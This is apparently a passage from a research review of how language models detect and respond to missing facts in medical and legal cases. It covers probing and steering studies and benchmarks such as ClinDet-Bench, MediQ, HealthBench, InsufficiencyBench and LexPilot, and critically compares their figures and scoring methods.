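| Method | Correct answers | Look-ups per question |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ups | 28.5% | 0 |
| Look-up at every step | 40.0% | 4.5 |
| Look-up when PULSE flags a step | 42.2% | 2.4 |

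Most of the improvement comes from the looked-up facts, since looking them up at every step helps nearly as much. PULSE needs only about half as many look-ups. The paper doesn't report PULSE's AUROC on law or compare the method with look-ups at random steps, so it isn't clear how accurately PULSE found legal errors.

PULSE responds to failures to recall knowledge, which differ from gaps in the stated facts. In Nadia's supermarket case, it might flag a step in which the model misstates the burden of proof, an error that a textbook could correct. But a model can state the law perfectly and still lack a fact that no textbook contains, such as how long the oil had been on the floor. Nothing in PULSE's training labels would train it to detect that omission.

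*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) describes another legal probe with a similar limitation. It looks for signals of the kinds of fact that mattered in earlier cases, but it detects facts that are present in a case, and an adviser also needs to notice those that are missing.

### Does the signal affect the answer?

A probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use when it answers. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the reply changes. In *steering*, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the hidden state while the model is running. They often calculate the direction by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones.

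Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found such directions using questions about passages. The directions transferred well to other passage collections and fairly well to SelfAware once the researchers had adjusted the cut-off. Adding a direction at full strength made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. At that strength, the direction makes the models abstain on almost all questions and does little to help them tell the two kinds apart. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers had selected each direction for its power to make the model say "unanswerable".

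The most relevant intervention on mathematics is in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026). The researchers used problems that lacked a necessary fact or contained a contradiction. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem really was unsolvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as unsolvable. The directions the two probes learned overlapped only partly. Hints in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable mainly affected the second signal, which fits the detection-to-abstention gap. However, the first probe may be less accurate than it appears. The researchers used one prompt saying that the problem was very probably unsolvable only with unsolvable problems, so the probe could have learned to recognise the prompt.

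Steering along these directions made a small Qwen model abstain more on unsolvable problems. It also raised abstention on solvable ones from 1% to as much as 60 to 80%, unless the researchers steered only where the first probe had classified the problem as unsolvable. In Gemma and Llama, probes could also read the internal signals and steering changed them as intended, but steering had no measurable effect on abstention.

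Even when steering works across different kinds of question, the common element may have nothing to do with missing information. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests. Steering with one direction also changed abstention on the other two kinds of prompt. A request for lock-picking instructions isn't missing any facts, so the three directions more likely share a tendency to decline than a way of detecting missing information.

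Studies in medicine also suggest that detecting a model's errors may not be enough to correct them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examined medical questions that a model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe identified these failures only modestly better than always guessing the more common category. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none corrected the errors reliably. Liu also cites work by Basu and colleagues in which a probe detected hazards in clinical triage with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to use the signal.

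A model may use the information even if steering fails, because the researchers may have steered in the wrong direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the direction that best detects truthfulness or sentiment is almost never the one that best changes it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that a representation can also affect behaviour even if the probes that researchers tried can't read it.

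A more direct test would take a direction learned from incomplete mathematics problems and remove it while the model reads medical cases. If the model then stopped asking for the missing blood test but handled complete cases as well as before, the two fields would share something that the model uses. For this conclusion to hold, removing random directions would have to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Like a test of training, this test would need cases in which the missing fact makes no difference.

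## Tests of models on incomplete medical cases

Few medical benchmarks include cases in which a missing fact makes no difference to the answer. ClinDet-Bench does, because Watanabe and colleagues built it from clinical scores, which turn a patient's findings into points and compare the total with a fixed threshold. Using these scores is about as close to solving an arithmetic word problem as a medical task can be. Other benchmarks are more like doctors' actual work, but the more realistic they are, the less clear it is what counts as a correct answer.

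### Scores with a fixed threshold

In the CHADS₂ stroke-risk score, an earlier stroke counts two points, the other four items (including an age of 75 or more) count one each, and a total of two or more means high risk. A reader can check whether incomplete notes are enough to classify a patient by adding up the points twice, first assuming every unmentioned item is absent and then assuming every one is present. If both totals fall on the same side of the threshold, the missing items can't change the result.

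| What the notes say about a 65-year-old man | Lowest total | Highest total | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure and an earlier stroke, but no diabetes or heart failure | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| An earlier stroke; nothing about the other conditions | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| No stroke, heart failure or high blood pressure; nothing about diabetes | 0 | 1 | No |
| Nothing about any of these conditions | 0 | 5 | Can't tell |

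All but the third patient follow examples from Watanabe and colleagues. (They give the second patient's lowest total as 3, apparently forgetting that his notes no longer mention high blood pressure, but the answer is the same.)

A physician on the team wrote cases like these for 16 scores, covering conditions from appendicitis to sepsis. Of the 188 cases, 64 were complete, 60 were incomplete but decidable, and 64 were undecidable. Models had to choose between "Met", "Not met" and "Unable to determine". The team first asked each model to explain the scores and counted only the scores it explained correctly, to avoid mistaking ignorance of a score for a failure of reasoning.

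The table gives the share of correct answers. The first three columns of figures are for a basic prompt, and the last is for a prompt that included worked examples.

| Model | Complete | Incomplete but decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% | 9% | 96% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 39% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 58% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 98% | 53% | 97% |
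| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 95% | 60% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 83% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 91% | 41% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 74% | 52% | 90% |

All eight models handled the complete cases almost perfectly, so they could do the arithmetic. But GPT-5.2 gave a definite verdict in 91% of the undecidable cases, although "Unable to determine" was one of its three options. Watanabe and colleagues had found similar results for this model in an earlier version of the study with only 94 cases, where it scored 93% on complete cases, 85% on decidable ones and 11% on undecidable ones.

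Models and prompts that did better on undecidable cases tended to do worse on decidable ones, as one would expect if they differed mainly in general caution. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's score on undecidable cases rose from 64% to 75% when the researchers told it to reason step by step and warned it strongly against mistakes, but its score on decidable cases fell from 83% to 74%. The overall correlation between the two scores weakened from −0.45 with 94 cases to −0.35 with 188, which isn't statistically significant.

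### What silence in the notes means

Watanabe and colleagues classified 245 errors that the models made while reasoning step by step. In 186 (76%), the model filled in a missing item with a plausible value, typically by treating an unmentioned condition as absent. (The figure was 82% in the smaller version of the study.) In another 41, the model treated the missing information as settling the answer, and either said the score was impossible to calculate or chose the more severe verdict to be safe. The models did worse on longer scores, recognising 59% of undecidable cases when a score had five items or fewer but only 32% when it had more.

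Watanabe and colleagues conclude that current models have fundamental difficulty considering every value a missing fact could take. But part of the problem may be a difference in convention. Doctors often leave normal findings out of their notes, so a reader who sees no mention of a stroke may reasonably assume there wasn't one. ClinDet-Bench's answer key instead treats anything unmentioned as unknown, and the basic prompt doesn't state this rule. A model that assumes "no stroke" is filling in a missing value, much like the Spanish child who filled in 7 euros for the friend's missing amount.

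The results with worked examples fit this explanation. The examples worked through three patients using a newer score related to CHADS₂ that isn't in the test. They marked each unmentioned item as "0 or 1", then compared the lowest and highest possible totals with the threshold. With these examples, every model got at least 88% of both the decidable and the undecidable cases right, although six of the eight did slightly worse on complete cases.

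With Watanabe and colleagues' examples, five of the eight models did better on both undecidable and decidable cases than with the basic prompt. The other three improved on undecidable cases but lost between 2 and 8 points on decidable ones. The five models' results are evidence against the paper's claim that reducing premature conclusions inevitably increases unnecessary abstention. Three example patients with a stroke-risk score also improved the average across 16 other scores, including those for pancreatitis and liver disease, although the paper says that such examples generalise poorly beyond particular scores. This is transfer within medicine, but of an easy kind, because the procedure is the same every time. Like the format in Judge-Then-Solve, the examples made the models check what was missing before they answered.

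Nobody knows how doctors would do on these cases. The researchers didn't test any doctors because they reasoned that a person who follows the rules would theoretically score 100%. That is also true of the word problems with a deleted number, yet many adults mistook those for complete ones.

### Removing the key fact from an exam question

Most medical questions have no scoring table to show whether a missing fact matters. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from two medical question banks. They had GPT-4.1-mini delete from each one the fact whose absence would make the known answer hardest to reach. They then tested models on the complete and incomplete questions, with and without an option to abstain.

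To check whether abstaining was right, annotators read a sample of 49 incomplete questions and judged whether a clinician would hold back, ask for more information or order tests. They said yes for 38. They thought a clinician could still have answered the other 11 confidently, even though the computer had deleted the clue it rated most important. These judgments are opinions about good practice, so they don't prove that abstaining was right.

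The Qwen models in this sample abstained on 5 of the 38 questions where abstention was right, a recall of 13%, and on 2 of the 11 where it wasn't. Five of the seven abstentions, or 71%, were therefore justified, and Machcha and colleagues conclude from this that unnecessary abstention is rare. But abstention was right for 78% of all the questions, so a model that abstained at random would have done about as well. The sample is too small to show whether the models could tell the two kinds of question apart.

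The full collection is more informative. The table shows how often some of the models abstained on one of the question banks when allowed to.

| Model | Complete question | Key fact deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 21% |
| Phi-4 | 2% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 3% |

These models differ far more in how readily they abstain than in how they respond to the deletion. Some abstentions on complete questions may be sensible, since Qwen2.5-7B gets only 46% of those questions right when it has to answer. The models were also told that exactly one option was correct and asked for their best effort, which pushed them towards answering.

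The published tables for this question bank list an abstention rate of zero for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two smaller GPT models in every condition. Those zeros may be unreliable. In the condition with step-by-step reasoning and no examples, GPT-4o's results on complete and incomplete questions are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

GPT-4.1's accuracy is more informative. When the model had the option to abstain, it chose the original answer to 82% of the complete questions and 65% of the incomplete ones. The deleted fact evidently mattered, but the model could still guess right about two times in three. Those odds may justify a harmless treatment while someone looks for the missing fact, but not an operation. By the reasoning behind the treatment threshold, some of these questions have no correct response until we know how the answer will be used.

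### Letting the model ask

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned exam questions into conversations to test whether models would ask for missing facts, as doctors usually can. The model playing the doctor starts with a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, it can ask the patient something or give its final answer. A second model plays the patient and replies by picking relevant facts from the full record.

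When the researchers simply told models that they could ask questions, average accuracy was 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when the models had to answer immediately from the same opening facts. The models asked no questions in most conversations.

| | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the patient | 46.3% | 36.7% |
| Opening facts, no questions allowed | 58.5% | 45.6% |
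| Opening facts, questions allowed | 55.1% | 42.2% |
| Opening facts, questions allowed, best method | 60.9% | 50.2% |
| Full record | 84.7% | 55.8% |

GPT-3.5's questions obtained useful information. When Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions from its conversations and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, the model scored about 2 points higher with that paragraph than with the opening facts alone. The model had trouble using that information when it was scattered through a repetitive dialogue.

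The best method required the model to write down its reasons and rate its confidence on a five-point scale, three times, and then average the ratings. The model asked another question if the average was too low. For GPT-3.5, this improved accuracy by 22.3% over simply allowing questions, and Li and colleagues report that it closed about half of the gap between the opening facts and the full record. Asking questions closed less of the gap for the stronger model, Llama 3 70B, raising its accuracy by 2.4 points out of a possible 26.

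These are old models, and current ones may ask far more. The design also has a limitation that newer models would not remove. MediQ counts the exam's original answer as correct and judges questions only by whether they lead to it. A model that guesses well loses nothing by failing to ask, and Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about patients it knew nothing about. (When Kirichenko and colleagues used MediQ to test abstention, they counted every such answer as a failure.)

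A model's final accuracy also combines two skills, deciding when to ask and choosing what to ask. *ALFA* (2025), which trains models to ask better clinical questions, separates them by having one fixed model decide when to stop and make the diagnosis, while only the model that writes the questions changes. Any rise in accuracy must then come from better questions.

### How much should one new fact change?

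A new fact usually makes a diagnosis more or less likely without settling it. Medical schools can test this kind of judgement with a *script concordance test*, in which the candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns one more fact and rates how much it strengthens or weakens that possibility. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain that the score depends on agreement with a panel of experts, who don't have to agree with one another.

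In the usual scoring method, an answer's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose a hospital patient has sharp chest pain that might come from a clot in the lung, and the new fact is that doctors paused the patient's blood thinner three days ago. If six of ten experts say this makes a clot much more likely, three say slightly more likely and one says it makes no difference, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. Even a good doctor won't score 100%, because nobody always picks the most popular answer.

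Liam McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such questions from ten sources and compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 fully qualified doctors. In the first version of their study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8% and the reasoning model o1-preview 58.5%. The later version, published in 2025, covered ten models. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, the best scored 67.8%. The models did about as well as first- or second-year medical students and worse than senior residents.

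The most relevant finding, reported in The Gateway, is that the models treated irrelevant new details as important about 90% of the time. In ClinDet-Bench, by contrast, models often overlooked missing facts that mattered. A model could make both errors if it never works out what the answer would be without the fact.

The question format may cause some of this overreaction, since introducing a new fact suggests that it matters. But the medical students and doctors answered questions in the same format, and the best of them did better.

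A panel is a less reliable authority than a points table, because a candidate who avoids a mistake that most of the experts share loses marks. The source of the uncertainty in a question also isn't always clear. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* notes that it could come from missing information or from a lack of evidence-based recommendations, and only the first resembles a missing premise. The candidate also never has to notice that information is missing, because each question supplies the next fact.

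### Listing what could still be true

When the facts fit several illnesses, a doctor draws up a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the conditions that could explain them. This list is the medical version of the set of answers that the facts support, except that some are much more probable than others.

Two studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about how well models list possible diagnoses. Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 models, gradually adding information about each patient. With complete information, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that they failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues found in *Science* that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency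 cases. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, o1's list contained the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 published puzzle cases and put it first in 52%.

The studies define success differently. For the *Science* figure, a list is successful if it includes the true illness, even if it leaves out a dangerous alternative that a doctor should rule out. Rao and colleagues judged the list as a separate task. Their two percentages aren't directly comparable either, since compiling a good list is harder than naming one illness when all the results are available.

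The scoring can also reward a model for including too much. In another part of the *Science* study, o1 scored 89% on managing patients, compared with 34% for physicians. The critic allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme added up credit for 22 items and deducted nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests, so a model that recommended everything would score very well. On a ward, the same advice would start the cascades of tests and treatment that American internists described. The result is still evidence that o1 could identify what to consider, but not that it could judge when to stop investigating.

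Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench*, also from 2026, is closer to everyday hospital work. It gives AI agents a patient's records and a written policy, and the agents have to investigate and reach a verdict. In some cases the records don't support any verdict, and the correct response is to defer. The best of 16 systems reached 76.1% accuracy, and all 16 were too quick to give a verdict in cases where they should have deferred.

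The researchers also checked whether the agents had done the necessary work, and accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when only verdicts that followed a sound investigation counted. This check matters especially for missing information, because an agent that hasn't opened the laboratory results can't determine whether a blood test is missing from the record or is in the part it hasn't read.

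### People who leave things out

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health don't know which facts matter. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging replies to them. A model checks which criteria a reply meets, and each one met adds or subtracts points.

One group of conversations tests *context-seeking*, which is whether the model asks for information it needs but lacks. The physicians sorted these conversations by whether they already contained enough context, so a model can lose points for asking too much as well as too little. Another group separates uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty that would remain anyway, which is roughly the difference between missing data about a patient and the limits of medical knowledge. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score at the time, 60%.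 Models generally did worse on context-seeking than on recognising emergencies.

A good reply often has to both ask a question and give an answer. If a parent writes that a baby has a fever but doesn't give the baby's age, a useful reply asks for the age and also says that a baby under three months needs urgent medical attention. This is a conditional answer, like "3n − 5" for Ana's pencils, but it puts the dangerous case first. A model that only asked for the age would have noticed the missing information but could still delay urgent care. HealthBench's criteria can give a reply credit for several things, including both the question and the warning, whereas ClinDet-Bench accepts only one of three fixed verdicts.

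HealthBench grades a model's responses but doesn't measure what people do with them. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied that in a randomised trial. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

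When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

Incomplete accounts explain part of the drop. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out relevant information. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, so about half of the people who received a useful suggestion didn't include it in their final answer. A model that always asked for the missing symptom would fix only the incomplete accounts.

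The participants were also acting out a written description, so they had the relevant facts in front of them. Someone with real pain may not know which symptoms are relevant, but may also try harder to explain them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might get more of the relevant facts from users.

### Do scores predict judgement?

None of these studies tested the same models on both clinical scores and cases that call for graded judgement. GPT-4o appears in both ClinDet-Bench and the script concordance study. It had the lowest score of the eight models on decidable cases and the highest of the first four on script concordance, but one model is not enough to calculate a correlation.

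Models that do well on one kind of test often do not do well on a similar one. In ClinDet-Bench, models with near-perfect scores on complete cases scored anywhere from 9% to 64% on undecidable ones. Harvard Medical School describes a study in which four models did well on exam-style medical questions but worse when they had to gather the same kind of information through conversation. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly interactions with real people would go.

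The results with worked examples are another reason for doubt. Models given three examples nearly solved ClinDet-Bench because one procedure works for every case in it. No such procedure exists for deciding how much pausing a blood thinner should raise suspicion of a clot, or which of a caller's unmentioned symptoms to ask about first.

Failing to calculate the scores correctly is probably more informative about a model than succeeding. A model that overlooks missing stroke history when the rules assign two points to a stroke is unlikely to weigh it properly when there are no rules. But a model that gets every score right may still be unable to work out what to do next. For the 65-year-old whose notes mention none of the CHADS₂ conditions, "unable to determine" is the correct answer about his score. If he is awake, the next step is to ask him about strokes, which takes almost no effort. If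 he is unconscious and nobody can reach his family, a doctor considering a blood thinner has to weigh how likely an earlier stroke is against the danger of bleeding, and can't work out how to do that from the range of possible scores, 0 to 5.

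## Tests of models on incomplete legal cases

Most legal tests give language models facts that a lawyer has already picked out as relevant. Lou and Shin (2026) note in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that people without lawyers, who have to pick out the facts themselves, often omit material ones or bury them in a long story. About three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases that reach American state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer.

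A few recent tests deliberately leave information out of legal cases. Nearly all of them omit facts, which somebody could supply if asked the right question. Researchers have done much less to test whether models notice when the law itself does not settle a case.

### Unemployment claims in Colorado

For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department, which decides whether people who have lost or left a job can receive unemployment benefits. The department gave them the guidance it uses to train its staff, and they wrote 250 questions based on it. In 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four facts needed for a decision, so the right answer was "inconclusive". Every system tested received the relevant statutes, regulations and guidance with each question.

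| System | Complete cases | Cases lacking needed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, detailed instructions | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist | 89% | 89% |

The four systems averaged 15% on the incomplete cases with a basic prompt. A program that always replied "inconclusive" would have beaten all of them overall. But the basic prompt called for a "clear determination" and did not include the option to decline, so the 15% partly measures how well the systems followed instructions. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 abstained on 62 to 68% of incomplete mathematics problems, but the prompts differ too much for a fair comparison of the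 two fields. The ranking of the models also varies between tests. GPT-5.2 did best of the three on the legal test, although it recognised only 9% of the undecidable cases in ClinDet-Bench.

The detailed instructions required the systems to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. Afane and colleagues conclude that such prompts over-correct, making systems withhold decisions even in clear cases. This describes GPT-5.2 well, but Gemini lost only two points on complete cases and Sonnet gained six. The over-correction was more consistent when they combined GPT-5.2 with elaborate prompting methods, such as a debate between several copies of the model, and also told it to look for gaps. These combinations caught 84 to 96% of the incomplete cases but got only 50 to 74% of the complete ones right.

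Under the basic prompt, Sonnet denied benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although nothing in them disqualified the claimant. A court might rule against whoever has the burden of proof once all the evidence is in, but an agency that can still telephone the employer has no reason to rule on that basis yet.

Deciding a case before enough is known can do great harm. In the mid-2010s, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud without adequate evidence. Many of them lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered, and at least one person took her own life after receiving $50,000 in penalties. The system was older than today's language models, and Afane and colleagues blame its design, which gave it no way to detect missing information.

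### A pay cut, item by item

Afane and colleagues' checklist method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), splits the work between three copies of the model. The first lists what the guidance requires. The second compares each item with the facts and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. The third reviews their work and decides whether any remaining gap could change the outcome. If one could, the system answers "inconclusive" and names the facts still needed.

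One of their examples concerns a worker who quit after the employer cut their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer said that the cut was permanent and due to budget constraints. The worker left within a week, and the usual local rate for the job was $32 to $38. Under the guidance, the cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms. Going through the guidance by hand gives roughly this:

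| What the guidance calls for | What the claim contains |
|---|---|
| The size of the cut | $35 to $25, against a local rate of $32 to $38 |
| Whether the worker objected | Only that the worker quit within a week |
| Whether the cut applied to one person or to everyone in the same class | Nothing |
| The employer's finances and the state of the economy | "Budget constraints" |
| Whether similar workers accepted the cut | Nothing |

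Under SPEC's rules, a claim has a gap if it doesn't mention a factor that the law requires someone to consider. The system should therefore withhold a decision and suggest asking the employer who else took the cut.

Some missing facts wouldn't matter if the known facts were different. If the worker had signed an agreement accepting $25 an hour, the claim would fail the second requirement, and it wouldn't matter how many colleagues had done the same. Similarly, missing information doesn't matter for the patient whose earlier stroke already puts him in the high-risk group. Afane and colleagues' questions are either complete or lack a critical fact, so their test can't show whether a system would recognise when a missing fact doesn't matter. A system could score well by objecting whenever an item on the list was missing.

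Much of the improvement seems to come from the checklist itself. Sonnet caught 44% of incomplete cases with detailed instructions, 75% when a single copy did all three steps in one pass, and 89% with three separate copies. Accuracy on complete cases was 90%, 83% and 89%, respectively.

A study of real adjudicators found that they sought more facts in 87% of claims, and Afane and colleagues infer that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger in practice. Its advantage over the basic systems would be larger, but if 87% of claims were inconclusive, GPT-5.2 with detailed instructions would score about 87% overall (0.87 × 90% + 0.13 × 68%), only two points behind SPEC. A program that labelled every claim inconclusive would also score 87%.

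### Naming what a question leaves out

In Colorado a system could score a point by answering only "inconclusive". *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) is harder, because it also tests whether a model can identify what is missing. It contains 58 complete legal queries and 144 versions that lack something material. The queries cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. Practising attorneys annotated the queries and sorted the missing elements into eight categories.

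The main score, F2, combines two quantities. Recall (R) is the share of the missing elements that the model names, and precision (P) is the share of the elements it names that really are missing. The formula is

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives recall more weight than precision. Suppose Nadia, who slipped on oil in a supermarket, asks a chatbot about her claim without mentioning how long the oil had been there or which state she was in. One model asks only about the oil, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Another asks for ten facts, including both of the missing ones, so its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1. Both get an F2 of 0.56. On the more common F1 score, which weights the two equally, the first model would get 0.67 and the second 0.33.

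F2 therefore penalizes unnecessary questions only lightly, yet none of the ten leading models scored above 0.46. Their median recall was 0.44, so a typical model failed to identify more than half of what the attorneys considered missing. Some models hedged on everything, while others made up the missing fact without saying so and answered. No model both flagged the incomplete queries and answered the complete ones directly.

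The low scores may partly reflect disagreement about which facts are material. A chatbot that asked Nadia whether she was wearing sensible shoes would lose precision if the attorneys hadn't listed footwear, even though some lawyers would want to know.

### When the right case isn't on the list

The missing information may also be a legal authority, such as an earlier decision that settles the point. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models notice when such an authority is missing. The questions come from CaseHOLD, a collection of passages in which an American court cites an earlier case. The model must pick which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the citing court attributed to that case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from elsewhere. The model could also choose a sixth option, that none of the holdings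 was right.

Demir tested ordinary language models and also *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev and pplx-decider are two examples.

| Model | Picks a holding when none is right | Abstains when the right holding is there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |
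| pplx-decider | 57% | 2% |
| Jev | 30% | 26% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also abstained on a quarter of the questions that had a correct holding. Gemini was better at telling which questions had one. It abstained on 62% of the questions without a correct holding and 4% of those with one, a difference of 58 percentage points, compared with 44 for Jev. Most of the ordinary models in this test were cheap and ran on low reasoning settings, so stronger models might do better.

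Demir also considered accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agrees and sending the rest to a person. This reduced wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether a lawyer should want this much caution depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Nobody has measured that, and the stakes may be different for a person drafting a first motion alone than for a large firm.

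### What training on legal cases teaches

Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 questions of this type with the right answers marked. Before training, it chose "none" for 78% of the questions without a correct holding and 58% of those with one. After training, the figures were 62% and 7%, so the difference had grown from 20 percentage points to 55. Training on legal questions can evidently teach a model to recognise a gap, at least when the gaps in the test are made the same way as those in the training data.

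Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, tested whether models can decide if the stated facts establish a criminal charge under Chinese law. They built 11,478 pairs of cases in which one version supports the charge and the other changes a decisive condition. In nearly two-thirds of the pairs, the change gives the accused a justification or excuse, such as self-defence or being under the age of criminal responsibility. After ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs, two models classified about 99% of new pairs correctly.

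Wang and colleagues then tested the models on cases from other collections, in four versions: all the facts, fewer facts that still suffice, too few facts, and a bare accusation. The second version is a control, because a model that rejects every shortened case would fail it. The table shows the results on 200 cases from one of the collections. PROSE, the researchers' own method, makes a small, targeted change to the model's parameters.

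| Model | Accepts a charge without enough evidence | Rejects a charge with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 63% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the pairs | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B with PROSE | 50% | 14% |
| GLM-4-9B, no extra training | 84% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B, fine-tuned on the pairs | 97% | 2% |
| GLM-4-9B with PROSE | 49% | 8% |

Fine-tuning made both models almost certain to convict on too little evidence. They had probably learned to look for an excuse and to treat the charge as established when they found none, as with a bare accusation. Learning to respond to altered facts thus made the models worse at noticing missing facts, even though the subject, legal system and question format were the same.

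PROSE clearly helped GLM. Most of Qwen's improvement on these cases came from rejecting more charges overall, since its rejection rate rose by 13.5 percentage points for unsupported charges but also by 10.5 points for supported ones. Even with PROSE, both models accepted about half of the unsupported charges.

When evidence is missing in these cases, the right answer is a definite verdict rather than "I can't tell", because a criminal court resolves doubt in favour of the accused.

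A much larger training effort gives mixed evidence. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Thomson Reuters developed by training open Qwen models further for legal, tax and journalistic work. Its "robustness" tests include one of whether a query gives enough information. The larger model's average on legal tasks rose from 73.3 to 78.4, while its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 60.3. The smaller model improved on both, from 72.7 to 75.2 in law and from 48.7 to 56.3 in robustness. Robustness covers more than missing information, so these scores can't show how the training affected the ability to spot it. They do suggest that a model can get better at legal work without becoming more robust.

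### Asking the client

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, first tested what people leave out when they describe a legal problem. They gave eight law students and eight other undergraduates two minutes to read about a real case, then took the materials away and asked them to write to a legal assistant as if they were the claimant. The law students included 87% of the details that experts considered important. The other students included 68%, though their messages were nearly as long. Since everyone had read the same facts, the difference suggests that legal knowledge helped the law students see which ones mattered. The exact figures are uncertain because the groups were so small.

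The researchers then built complete and incomplete consultations from 432 Chinese civil judgments. In the incomplete versions, the client leaves out the facts that decided the dispute. Without special instructions, three leading models explicitly pointed out the gap in only 4 to 7% of their replies to incomplete consultations, and went straight to a verdict in 34 to 41%.

Telling the models to ask when necessary helped, but they remained unreliable. The best of the ten, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 out of 1 at distinguishing complete consultations from incomplete ones. When the researchers required it to ask something and allowed it two attempts, in 74% of cases it asked at least one relevant question that the client could answer. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in Chinese law, was better than all five open general models at noticing missing information but worse than most of them at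 asking for it. Noticing and asking seem to be partly separate skills in law too.

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the questions improved predictions of the court's decisions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the real verdicts, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Incomplete account, no questions | After asking its own questions | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
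| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

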